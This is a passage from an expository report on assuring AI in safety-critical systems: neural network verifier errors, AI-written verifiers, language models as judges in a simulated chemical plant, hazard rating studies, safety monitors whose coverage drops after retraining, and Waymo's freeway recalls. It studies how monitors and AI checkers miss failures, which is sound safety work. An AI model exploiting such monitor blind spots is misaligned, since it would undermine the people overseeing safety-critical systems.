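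Two other tests use problems with answers set in advance to catch such errors. One uses the networks built from 3-SAT problems, half of which have a solution. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gave 14 incorrect results on these, and CORA gave one. The other, SoundnessBench, includes false properties whose counterexamples are hard for standard searches to find. NeuralSAT made eight errors on it. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 problems but got the last one wrong, and the penalty ranked it below a tool that had solved only 53.

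One known error in 3,165 answers is a good record for research software, but by the rule for a test with one failure, it supports only an error rate below about one in 670 on similar problems. Even if the chance of a false proof were one in 1,000, a network that failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours when its proof was false would add 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, a hundred times the aviation limit.

### A verifier written by AI

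Vibecheck, the AI-written runner-up, beat α,β-CROWN on SoundnessBench. Its developers call it "vibe-coded". *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) defines vibe coding as describing the intended program in ordinary language and accepting the generated code with little or no review. Vibecheck finished with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and none of its 3,108 answers was incorrect.

Two established tools made dozens of errors and this one made none that anyone detected, so human authorship is a poor guide to a verifier's reliability. But this clean record can't show that the verifier's error rate is below about one in 1,000. Many of the problems had also been public since earlier competitions, so its developers could have revised the code until it solved them. A new aircraft function might expose bugs that those problems do not.

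AI agents can also be wrong about their own work. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, Vojdani (2026) describes asking an agent to build and validate a tool, then finding that its demonstration gave unexpected output. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* argues that unguided vibe coding is unsuitable where safety standards apply, because those for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment require traceable evidence that software behaves correctly.

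*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying the code of a mature neural network verifier as close to infeasible. It is more practical to make the verifier supply evidence for each answer.

### What the remedies cost

A verifier can write out its proof for a separate, much smaller program to check. For the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the written proof could consist of the split at x = 1 and the inequalities that give f(x) ≥ 0 on each side. The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole range and that each inequality follows, regardless of how the verifier found them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that engineers then have to verify only the checker.

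According to *PICID* (2025), only a few verifiers produce proofs, and some of those proofs leave out many steps. Researchers have formally verified just one checker, and it works only for small networks because it lacks shortcuts that verifiers commonly use. PICID writes its proofs in a format that existing checkers for other logic problems can read.

Proofs can also be very long, since every case the verifier splits off needs its own argument. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens them by deleting intermediate results that the final proof never uses. Some verifiers save time by analysing a simplified network. For these, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts, one showing that the simplified network has the property and the other showing that the original must then have it too. The competition's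 organisers hope to require written proofs eventually.

A checked proof protects against bugs in the verifier but not against rounding errors, unless the proof accounts for rounding. For example, Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier issued false certificates because of rounding.

Engineers can avoid most rounding problems by running the network on whole numbers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as the total never becomes too large for the computer to store. This is easy to guarantee, because the product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total has room for about 131,000 of them. Jia and Rinard recommend such networks, and Szász and colleagues regard a similar format, fixed-point arithmetic, as a promising route to practical soundness. The main drawback is that converting the weights to integers changes the network, so engineers have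 to remeasure its accuracy and prove its properties again with a verifier that handles integers.

If the network has to use ordinary floating-point numbers, engineers can keep the chip, libraries, batch size and order of every addition constant, and have the verifier follow the same order. The proof then applies only to that configuration. A library update that speeds up the network may also change the order of addition and invalidate the proof. Keeping the order constant can slow parallel chips, whose variable results also cause difficulties in older plants. The verifier also needs details that the usual network file formats leave out.

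Aviation has a formal process, called tool qualification, for deciding when engineers may rely on a tool. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces a required check and nobody verifies its output. The requirements depend on how much harm an error in the tool could do. A program that generates flight code has to meet strict standards because it could put a new fault into the aircraft, while a verifier faces lighter ones because it can only miss an existing fault. The verifier's developers still have to define what it must do and in which environment, and show that it does so.

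That would be awkward for a tool like α,β-CROWN, which relies on PyTorch, Nvidia's GPU software and, for some problems, a commercial solver. An update to any of these could mean repeating part of the work. But the rule applies only to tools whose output nobody verifies. If a small qualified program checks every proof, the verifier that found the proofs doesn't need to be qualified, even if an AI wrote it and nobody has read its code.

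## Using AI to check AI or to write the safety argument

A small program can check a mathematical proof because every step follows fixed rules, but much of what AI now produces has no such rules. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of Whisper, an OpenAI system that turns speech into text and sometimes adds phrases nobody spoke. In a medical record, this can produce a wrong list of prescribed drugs. A fixed rule can reject a drug that doesn't exist, but not a real drug that the doctor never mentioned. A language model can at least check whether the whole record makes sense.

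Another reason to use language models is that safety cases take a lot of work to write and review. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Writing one by hand can take months, and reviewers with so much to read may check its presentation more closely than its argument. Engineers have therefore begun to use language models to screen the output of other models and to draft or criticise hazard analyses and assurance cases.

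### Screening commands to a chemical plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) let language models operate a simulated acetone plant. The models could start standby pumps, change the production rate or adjust the targets of the automatic controllers. Each of 20 scenarios introduced one to three faults, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of them. Separate safety functions could shut the plant down whatever the models did.

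The experiment compared several ways of checking the model's commands before they took effect. In one, a second call to the same model approved or rejected each command. In another, a simulation projected the next 30 minutes on an exact copy of the plant. Fixed rules checked that the command was permitted, that it followed the operating procedures, and that the evidence cited for it was in a trusted log. The table shows in how many of the 20 scenarios the plant stopped.

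| Model giving the commands | No check | Same model as judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding only at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Total of 100 runs | 43 | 46 | 38 | 32 | 36 |

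The judge did not help overall. It let through some commands that led to stops and rejected others that might have saved the plant. Each combination ran only once, so the difference between 43 and 46 could easily be chance. Nearly every arrangement also failed the seven hardest scenarios, so there was little room to improve on seven stops. All four models are small and cheap, and a leading model might be a much better judge.

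The fixed rules did best, and they did more than block bad commands. In four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing when unchecked, but started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes when it had to satisfy the rules. Vyas and Mercangöz think filling in the required record may have guided it towards a useful command. However, the rules can't show what a permitted command will do. In one run without a check, GPT-5 nano lowered the target level of a leaking drum, which drained it faster, and the plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36. The simulation check led to a better choice, and the plant kept running.

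The experiment paused the plant while the models worked, but a real plant would keep running, and there would be no exact copy of it to simulate. With the simulation check, Qwen3 took more than five and a half minutes per decision, while one of the pump failures stops the plant in about seven minutes. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a similar design that hands control to the safety system if no safe plan is found in time. Its "validation agent" relies mainly on fixed rules and simulation results rather than a language model's assessment.

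Vyas and Mercangöz did not test human operators on the same faults, so their results do not show whether a person would have screened the commands better.

### Rating hazards

Studies have compared AI with human experts at hazard analysis. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). A table converts these ratings into a level. QM means that ordinary quality management is enough, while levels A to D require increasingly rigorous safety work.

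In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 such analyses from industrial projects, all written by certified engineers and all about cars that produce drive force when they shouldn't. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. The models were nearly perfect at listing who was at risk but much worse at describing how the accident would happen, and none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for agreement with the engineers' account. Some of that gap may come from the engineers' descriptions, which in one published example mention a downhill road that the scenario summary leaves out.

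On the final level, the best model had a macro-F1 of 0.26. This score weights rare and common levels equally, and perfect answers would score 1. A program with a few simple rules scored 0.17, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Errors in rating controllability were a major cause of the wrong levels. For a pedestrian crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down, one model gave the worst controllability rating and so assigned level D, while the engineers assigned B.

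That mistake would waste effort, but rating a hazard too low can leave it without protection. When the engineers had assigned level A, B or C, the models answered QM 14.9% of the time. Prompting them to write out their reasoning first raised this to 41.0%. Two engineers who reviewed each case agreed about 90% of the time, although they were reviewing existing analyses and might have agreed less if they had started from scratch.

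*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found a tendency in the same direction for cybersecurity. Across 18 questions, five models gave an average risk rating of 1.94, while human experts gave 3.60. The experts may have been too pessimistic, since nobody measured the true risks. But a company that replaced its experts with these models would probably protect itself against fewer threats.

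### Drafting and criticising the argument

The case for using language models is stronger when they act as critics. Researchers often ask them for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim in an assurance case, for instance that nobody tested the brakes in the rain. A good suggestion may reveal a gap that everybody missed, and an engineer can quickly discard the bad ones. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) tested a model on 75 hazard-loss pairs from a handbook, asking whether each hazard could lead to the paired loss. The model reported too many links, but some that were missing from the handbook's answers turned out to be real.

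The evidence for more than this is weak. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), written for NASA, reviewed 14 works, eight of which tested whether the method was effective. In one test, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and its answers fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had found. But the human answers in such tests came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have reproduced them. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked much of what a real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman concluded that the studies had not shown the method to be effective. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a test is still unreliable if the model may have seen the answers.

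Yu and colleagues tested four models as reviewers of assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. The models found some real problems, but also invented some and made comments too general to act on. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

Graydon and Lehman doubt that this supervision will work as well as people assume. Checking a fluent draft is a different task from writing one, and nobody knows how well people check them. They also doubt that AI will save much effort, because most of the effort in an assurance case goes into thinking, and engineers may think less if a tool does the typing for them. But people often write poor assurance cases too. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) expects that engineers who now have to justify using AI will one day have to justify working without it.

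### Who checks the checker

An AI checker becomes part of the system that engineers have to assure, so they need evidence of its error rate too. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in one output in 1,000, and a checker misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes. A dangerous output then gets through once in a million. To demonstrate the checker's miss rate, engineers have to see it catch about 3,000 of the model's mistakes in a row, which takes about 3 million outputs. If they don't trust the checker and add another of the same quality behind it, testing the second one takes about 3,000 mistakes that the first one missed, which means about 3 billion outputs.

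Somebody also has to decide which outputs are mistakes. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts agreed little about the quality of a model's defeaters. The automatic score it proposes is more consistent but may still be wrong. If experts disagree about one case in ten, testers cannot use their verdicts to show that a checker is wrong only once in 1,000.

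Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, point out that researchers had used language models to analyse the hazards of aircraft and medical pumps, but not the hazards of the analysis tools themselves. Such a tool can cite a standard that does not exist or write a requirement nobody can test. Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design, and counted by keyword how many of eight safeguards it identified. Two strong models together found all eight, while two weaker ones found three. Self-analysis may therefore work worst for tools built on weaker models, which need it most.

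### When a small program can settle the question

Engineers can stop adding checkers when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. On a power grid, for example, an operator may be able to relieve an overloaded line by opening and closing switches elsewhere. Fifty switches have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, but testing one combination takes a single calculation of how the power would flow.

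*Grid-Agent* (2025) uses a language model to propose such changes and a conventional power-flow solver to test them on a copy of the network. If a plan doesn't improve the grid, the system undoes it. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends letting the language model plan and explain but never calculate physical quantities. Engineers don't have to trust the solver completely, because a short program can check that, in the solver's answer, the power entering each junction equals the power leaving it and every voltage and line is within its limits.

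For these limits, the language model's error rate no longer affects safety, because a bad plan only wastes time. The guarantee still requires an up-to-date copy of the network, and this kind of calculation does not show whether the grid stays stable while the switches are moving.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to schedules, software and physical designs. They argue that if an assured conventional tool accepts the result, it doesn't matter how the AI produced it. They add that the tool must handle what the AI proposes. For instance, an aerodynamic simulator built for ordinary aeroplanes might not work for one whose left and right sides differ.

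A hazard analysis cannot be checked this way. Tetteh and colleagues' tool checks as much as conventional code can. For every command a controller can give, the code creates an entry for each of four ways the command could be unsafe, so the language model cannot skip one. Other fixed checks flag vague words such as "adequate" and standards that are not on a reference list. However, the language model writes the list of controllers, and the code creates no entries for a controller the model left out. A requirement to brake within 200 milliseconds would pass the vagueness check even if 200 milliseconds were too slow.

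When five models analysed the same three systems with this tool, the most thorough listed an average of 183 unsafe commands per system and the least thorough listed 45. No small program can check whether even the longer lists are complete, because finding a missing hazard requires the same knowledge of the world as the original analysis.

### Guardrails and better checkers

Developers often call an AI checker a guardrail. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), an announcement of a paper on the subject, suggests that this idea may be too simple and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. Engineers put a road barrier at a known bend and use crash tests to find out what it can stop, but saying that an AI checker "blocks unsafe commands" doesn't specify the hazard or the checker's error rate.

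It also leaves open what happens after the checker blocks an action. In the acetone plant, the judge could reject up to four proposals, after which the system took no new action. But taking no action at all stopped the plant in 18 of the 20 scenarios. Similarly, a car that rejects a steering command still needs a path to follow.

Bloomfield and Rushby criticize guardrails inside the model. These may help, but nobody can assure that they will, because they rely on the same picture of the situation as the model itself. Fixing failures as they appear may not help much. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Koopman in which two systems each fail once in a million demands. The first has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million demands, and the second has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, developers will have seen practically all of the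 first system's faults but only about 1% of the second's.

Bloomfield and Rushby still want AI checkers, as long as these are external. Many tasks that need AI also need AI to check them, and in their view systems for such tasks cannot be dependable without some outside check. They call for research on checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Where possible, they would put conventional guards behind the AI checkers, as in their design for cars.

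That standard is hard to meet. The judge in the acetone plant was the same model as the operator, so it was neither diverse nor more reliable, and even models from different companies share many errors. The standard is easier to meet when the task is narrower. A checker for medical records, for example, might only have to confirm that the doctor mentioned each drug on the list. As with any monitor, showing that it misses at most one invented drug in 100 would require it to catch about 300 in a row, and a hospital could arrange that test. If the transcription system invented a drug in one record in 1,000, a checker that missed one in 100 would reduce that to about one in 100,000. This would be well worth having, but the error rate would still be far above what aircraft and cars require.

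## What happens to the evidence when the AI changes

The evidence behind any assurance layer is about a particular AI in particular conditions, and companies that build learned systems expect to keep changing them. If a hospital tested its checker on 300 invented drugs, it would know how well the checker catches the mistakes of one version of the transcription system. A better version might make mistakes that are fewer but harder to spot, so the hospital would have to repeat the test.

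### What can change after approval

| What changes | Evidence that no longer holds | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Its measured failure rate, its calibration, proofs about it, and its monitor's coverage | Proofs about the monitor's calculations and the backup controller |
| The training data | The argument that the data represent the operating conditions, and detectors fitted to the old data | The hazard analysis |
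| Surrounding software or chips | Timing measurements, and proofs that assume one order of addition | Proofs in exact arithmetic |
| The whole architecture | All of the above, plus tests of the old modules and monitors that read signals between them | Monitors with their own sensors, though not their measured coverage |
| The vehicle | Stopping distances and every threshold based on them | Tests of perception, if the sensors are the same |
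| The world, or where people use the system | Test records, failure rates and calibration | Proofs about the network itself |

Changes to the vehicle or the world are easy to overlook because nobody has touched the AI. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle that a neural network steers between ten obstacles. A monitor corrects the network's commands to keep the vehicle farther from each obstacle than its braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. If a heavy load adds 25% to the mass and worn brakes lose 20% of their force, the braking distance grows by 56%. The car in the earlier example would then need about 22 metres to brake instead of 14.

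The monitor allowed collisions when it used the old values of mass and braking force. Updating the values removed the collisions but reduced performance somewhat. Stolz and colleagues propose linking the monitor to the vehicle's design models, so that an engineer who records a new mass also changes the monitor. Their method can't correct for brake wear that nobody has measured.

A statistical check may catch unrecorded changes. A barrier certificate is a function that shows a system will stay within a safe region, as long as the function's value meets a condition at every step. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates this value during operation and raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence that the condition isn't being met. "Anytime-valid" means the limit on false alarms holds however long the monitor runs.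 In tests on a robot arm, 83 of 180 runs with a fault left the safe region when nothing intervened. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs. An alarm can lock the arm's brakes, but this abandons the task, and the monitor needs time to gather enough evidence to raise the alarm.

### A safer driver and a less effective monitor

Retraining the AI can make a monitor less effective even if the monitor stays the same. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) demonstrated this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, using a neural network that drove a car in CARLA, a city traffic simulator. They saved the network at five stages of its training. Their monitor used conventional software and a lidar, a sensor the network did not use. It tracked objects ahead of the car and triggered emergency braking when a crash was imminent.

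The 2,400 scenarios combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each route had its own starting point and went through 15 other locations. The default traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the three harder levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

At every stage, the network first drove each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. This showed whether the monitor would have prevented that particular crash. If the monitor could have braked earlier, a false alarm might have slowed the car enough that it never met the hazard. The results at the default level were as follows.

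| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Over 100 km, the stage 2 network would crash 50 times on its own, and the monitor would prevent 38 of those crashes, leaving 12. The stage 5 network would crash 29 times on its own, but the monitor would prevent only about 16.5 of those, leaving 12.5. The extra training reduced only the number of crashes that the monitor could prevent.

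The increase was larger at the other levels, between 14% and 18%. Averaged over all four levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still applied at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, which is 39% too low.

The 4% increase at the default level could be chance, since Terrosi and colleagues trained the network only once and gave no margins of error. The rate rose at all four levels, but these results are not independent because they came from the same networks and routes. Training also reduced the monitored car's crashes overall between stage 1 and stage 5 at every level.

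Even at its best, this car crashed about once every three kilometres without its monitor, and Terrosi and colleagues warn against applying their figures to real vehicles. They consider the experiment proof that the effect can happen, but not evidence of how common it is. The replays also left out accidents caused by the monitor's false alarms. A better driver might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that cause the monitor to trigger dangerous emergency braking.

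### Why coverage depends on the AI

A monitor is better at handling some dangers than others, so its coverage depends on which dangers the AI creates. If qᵢ is the share of dangerous situations that are of type i, and cᵢ is the monitor's success rate on that type, then

coverage = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + …

Retraining the AI changes the shares, even if every cᵢ stays the same. A monitor might prevent 90% of accidents with objects ahead but only 10% of those with objects from the side.

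| Per million km | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers ahead | 80 | 20 |
| Dangers from the side | 20 | 30 |
| Total dangers | 100 | 50 |
| Coverage | 74% | 42% |
| Accidents | 26 | 29 |

The new AI creates half as many dangers, yet the car has more accidents. If dangers from the side had stayed at 20, accidents would have fallen to 20, even though coverage would have dropped to 50%. As long as the monitor's success rate on each type of danger stays the same, accidents can increase only if the AI creates more of at least one type. Engineers can look for such an increase, but they have to define the types narrowly enough, because the monitor's success rate can also vary within a type.

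Nobody appears to have repeated the driving experiment with a well-trained car. The closest later result comes from robotics. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from a picture whether each attempt had succeeded. This model stayed the same throughout and had no influence on the training. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%.

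In one common failure, the gripper kept holding the cube above the tray floor. The judge wrongly passed 31% of these failures without training and 50% with it. After training, more of the remaining failures had the cube below the tray's rim, where the rim hid the gap beneath it from the camera. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 cubes held below the rim and none of 160 held above it. Its original test had included only cubes held above the rim, and the judge had caught every one.

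Unlike the car, the robot became more reliable overall, because undetected failures of this kind fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. The main result comes from one judge, one task and one camera angle. Guan and colleagues also suspect that the simple design of their controller is partly why the remaining failures happened below the rim.

Both experiments show that engineers can't assume coverage will stay the same in another system, though they don't show how much it will change. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) accordingly defines its measures for a model and its monitor together, including the safety the monitor adds and the hazard that remains.

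### From separate modules to one model

Many driving systems consist of modules that pass information to one another. Perception produces a list of objects, prediction estimates where each will go, and planning chooses a path. A monitor can check the information at each step, for instance by comparing the object list with radar data or raising an alarm when a pedestrian suddenly disappears from the list.

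An end-to-end model maps sensor data directly to steering and braking and may not produce an object list. Terrosi and colleagues used this design and point out that their monitor could react only to the network's dangerous actions, not to errors in its components. This can leave less time to respond. In the Uber crash, a monitor that read the object labels could have detected a problem several seconds before impact. A monitor that used only the stopping distance, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², would have intervened about 1.9 seconds before impact. That would have been just enough time to stop the car, but only if the monitor's own sensors had detected the pedestrian.

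Developers can train the model to produce an object list as an extra output, which the old monitors can use as their input. However, even if the list is correct, the steering may not depend on it, so the car could hit a pedestrian who is on the list.

Other layers need replacing or recalibrating too. An out-of-distribution detector that uses a network's internal features cannot keep its old threshold with a new network, because the features mean something different. A monitor with its own lidar still works as designed, but it needs a new coverage estimate because the new model will probably fail in different ways.

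If a general-purpose model from an outside supplier replaces the modules, the supplier may update it without the system owner's control, so the owner can't assume that the approved version will stay in place (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). The owner can avoid this by running a fixed copy, but then has to install any improvements and security fixes deliberately.

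### Testing and proving each new version

Developers usually rerun a stored set of tests on every new version. These regression tests are good at showing that known faults have not returned, but much weaker at finding new ones. Passing 10,000 representative tests is evidence that the failure rate is below about one in 3,300. That evidence is weaker if developers have already adjusted the AI to pass those tests.

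Old recordings can't re-establish a monitor's coverage either. If engineers replay dangerous situations that the old AI created, an unchanged monitor will respond as it did before. Engineers need situations that the new AI has created, which become harder to collect as the AI improves. In the earlier example, the 3 million hours needed to collect 300 natural failures would become 6 million if a new version failed half as often. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) concludes that any change to the AI, monitor or backup controller requires a joint check of detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible.

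A proof about a network applies only to its exact weights, but a verifier may be able to reuse part of the work. The earlier example network, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), is never negative for x between 0 and 2. Suppose retraining changes it to

ReLU(x) − 1.1 × ReLU(x − 1)

The verifier can keep the old split at x = 1 and recalculate the bounds. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron still outputs 0. When x is between 1 and 2, the function equals 1.1 − 0.1x, which is at least 0.9. The property therefore still holds, and the verifier doesn't have to search for a new split.

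Another method is to prove that the old and new outputs never differ by more than the margin in the old proof. That fails here because f(0) is exactly zero, so there is no margin. Both methods work best when the weights have changed only slightly, and a new architecture may have no matching neurons to compare. Proofs that don't depend on the network are easier to keep. For example, the proof that a car can stop within 21 metres under the stated assumptions holds whatever AI is driving.

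### Checking the safety case in service

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to check whether a safety case still holds. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim. If a company claims in its safety case that its car loses track of a visible pedestrian less than once in 1,000 hours, the company counts how often this happens. A rate above the threshold means the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

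Such indicators can reveal a problem much sooner than accident statistics, but their relationship to accidents may change with the AI. In the driving experiment, the monitor's successful interventions fell from 0.38 to 0.17 per km between stages 2 and 5 at the default level, while crashes with the monitor in use rose slightly. A company counting interventions would have seen what looked like a large improvement. Developers can also reduce interventions by raising the alarm threshold, and *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that this can conceal declining safety.

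Automated certification pipelines are meant to keep the evidence matched to the current version of the AI. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Xiaofei Zhao (2026) proposes a machine-readable record for each safety claim, with the measured value, the test conditions and a link to the results. The record also contains a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the old record no longer matches the model. A program blocks the release unless every required claim has a valid record and an acceptable value.

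This prevents a company from accidentally relying on evidence about an old version, but it does not make the evidence sufficient. The method is a prototype, demonstrated on a text system that retrieves documents. Its rules for combining evidence also need justification. In one example, two models score 0.8 and 0.6 for resistance to malicious inputs, and the rule gives their combination the lower score, 0.6. But if the combination fails whenever either model fails, and the two fail on different inputs, the true score could be as low as 0.4.

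Frequent releases also give unsafe versions more chances to pass. Suppose a new version is released for testing every week, one in ten is unsafe, and the tests pass 5% of unsafe versions. The chance that at least one unsafe version passes in a year is about 23%.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise certain updates to a medical device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, though changes outside the plan may need one.

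For example, a plan might let a company retrain software that finds tumours in scans, provided that each new version still finds at least 90% of them. Finding 29 tumours in a row in a fresh, representative sample would be enough for 95% confidence, though a practical test could use a few hundred scans and allow some misses. Such a test is feasible because specialists can label the scans and the target is modest. No comparable test could show that a car with retrained software fails less than once in 100 million hours.

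A plan or pipeline must also test the network and its monitor together. In the driving experiment, a rule that compared only the networks would have approved replacing stage 2 with stage 5, because without the monitor, stage 5 had fewer crashes at every level. A combined test would have found the increase.

### Waymo's freeway repairs

Waymo's robotaxis have a strong record on injuries over 271 million miles, but the company frequently updates their software and has expanded where they drive. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that, before the launch, a Waymo engineering director noted that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity can be different there.

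Both caused trouble in 2026. Waymo described the construction problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to the report, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognise the zones, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

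Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also let remote staff give more help. It started installing the update on June 16, began resuming freeway service on June 25 and had updated all its driverless cars by June 29. The filing describes these changes but gives no test results for the new version.

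The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or injury. On November 6, a Waymo also tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California then barred the cars from its freeways until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

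Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles after robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes. At the end of November it had no software fix for the problem, but was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. A company spokesperson told Engadget, in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, that recalls are standard steps in improving the technology as it expands.

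The 13 entries in spring happened on only three days, probably because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. Three bad days in 38 is a rate of about one every 13 days. At that rate, Waymo would have needed about 38 days of similar freeway driving without an incident to be 95% confident that bad days had become any rarer, and about a year to show a tenfold reduction. These figures are rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Simulations and supervised tests can provide evidence faster if they reproduce the closures realistically. The autumn incidents show that the update left a serious problem, but they don't prove it was useless, because the cars may have driven many more freeway miles by then.

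A fault involving school buses followed a similar course. Some cars stopped for a bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* attributes this to a feature meant to stop the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The recall covered software released from August 20, 2025 onwards, which suggests that an update introduced the fault.

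Waymo updated its whole fleet by November 17, 2025, but most of the incidents happened afterward. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened an investigation in November 2026 into whether the update had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, so later changes may have helped.

The other recall in November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped on an officer's signal. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and it moved off and crashed. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the crash happened on May 8 and the updates began in mid-September. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed them on November 6, before it filed the recall.

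### Fast repair and lost evidence

Software updates are a major safety advantage. Waymo installed its June fix on its whole driverless fleet in 13 days, while a conventional recall may depend on thousands of owners taking their cars to a garage. If a company had to repeat years of testing before every fix, cars with known faults would stay on the road in the meantime.

An update can make a car safer while making it harder to show how safe the car is. Suppose a known fault causes an accident once in 100,000 hours. An update removes it, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the update introduces a new fault that causes an accident once in 10,000 hours. Installing the update reduces the expected accident rate from these faults from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the company should install it. However, nobody could claim a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour for the new version, because the possible new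 fault alone contributes 10⁻⁶, a hundred times that much.

Driving the new version can reduce the doubt. If 4,488 cars each drive 15 hours a day, the fleet covers about 470,000 hours in a week. Without earlier evidence, a week with no accidents would support a limit no lower than about one accident in 157,000 hours. If the company released a new version every week, the current version's driving alone could never support a much lower limit.

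Earlier evidence can help a great deal if there are good reasons to think the update did no harm. Suppose the old version had an accident rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and engineers are 95% confident that the new one is no worse. After a week with 470,000 accident-free hours, the 5% doubt adds at most about 0.05/(e × 470,000), or 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, to the average accident rate. This average is not equivalent to a 95% confidence limit, but it shows how much depends on the engineers' confidence in the update. They could base that confidence partly on how many earlier updates introduced no dangerous fault, in which case the school bus release would lower their confidence in the next one. Confidence is also easier to justify for a small change to one rule than for a retrained network, which may behave differently in any situation.

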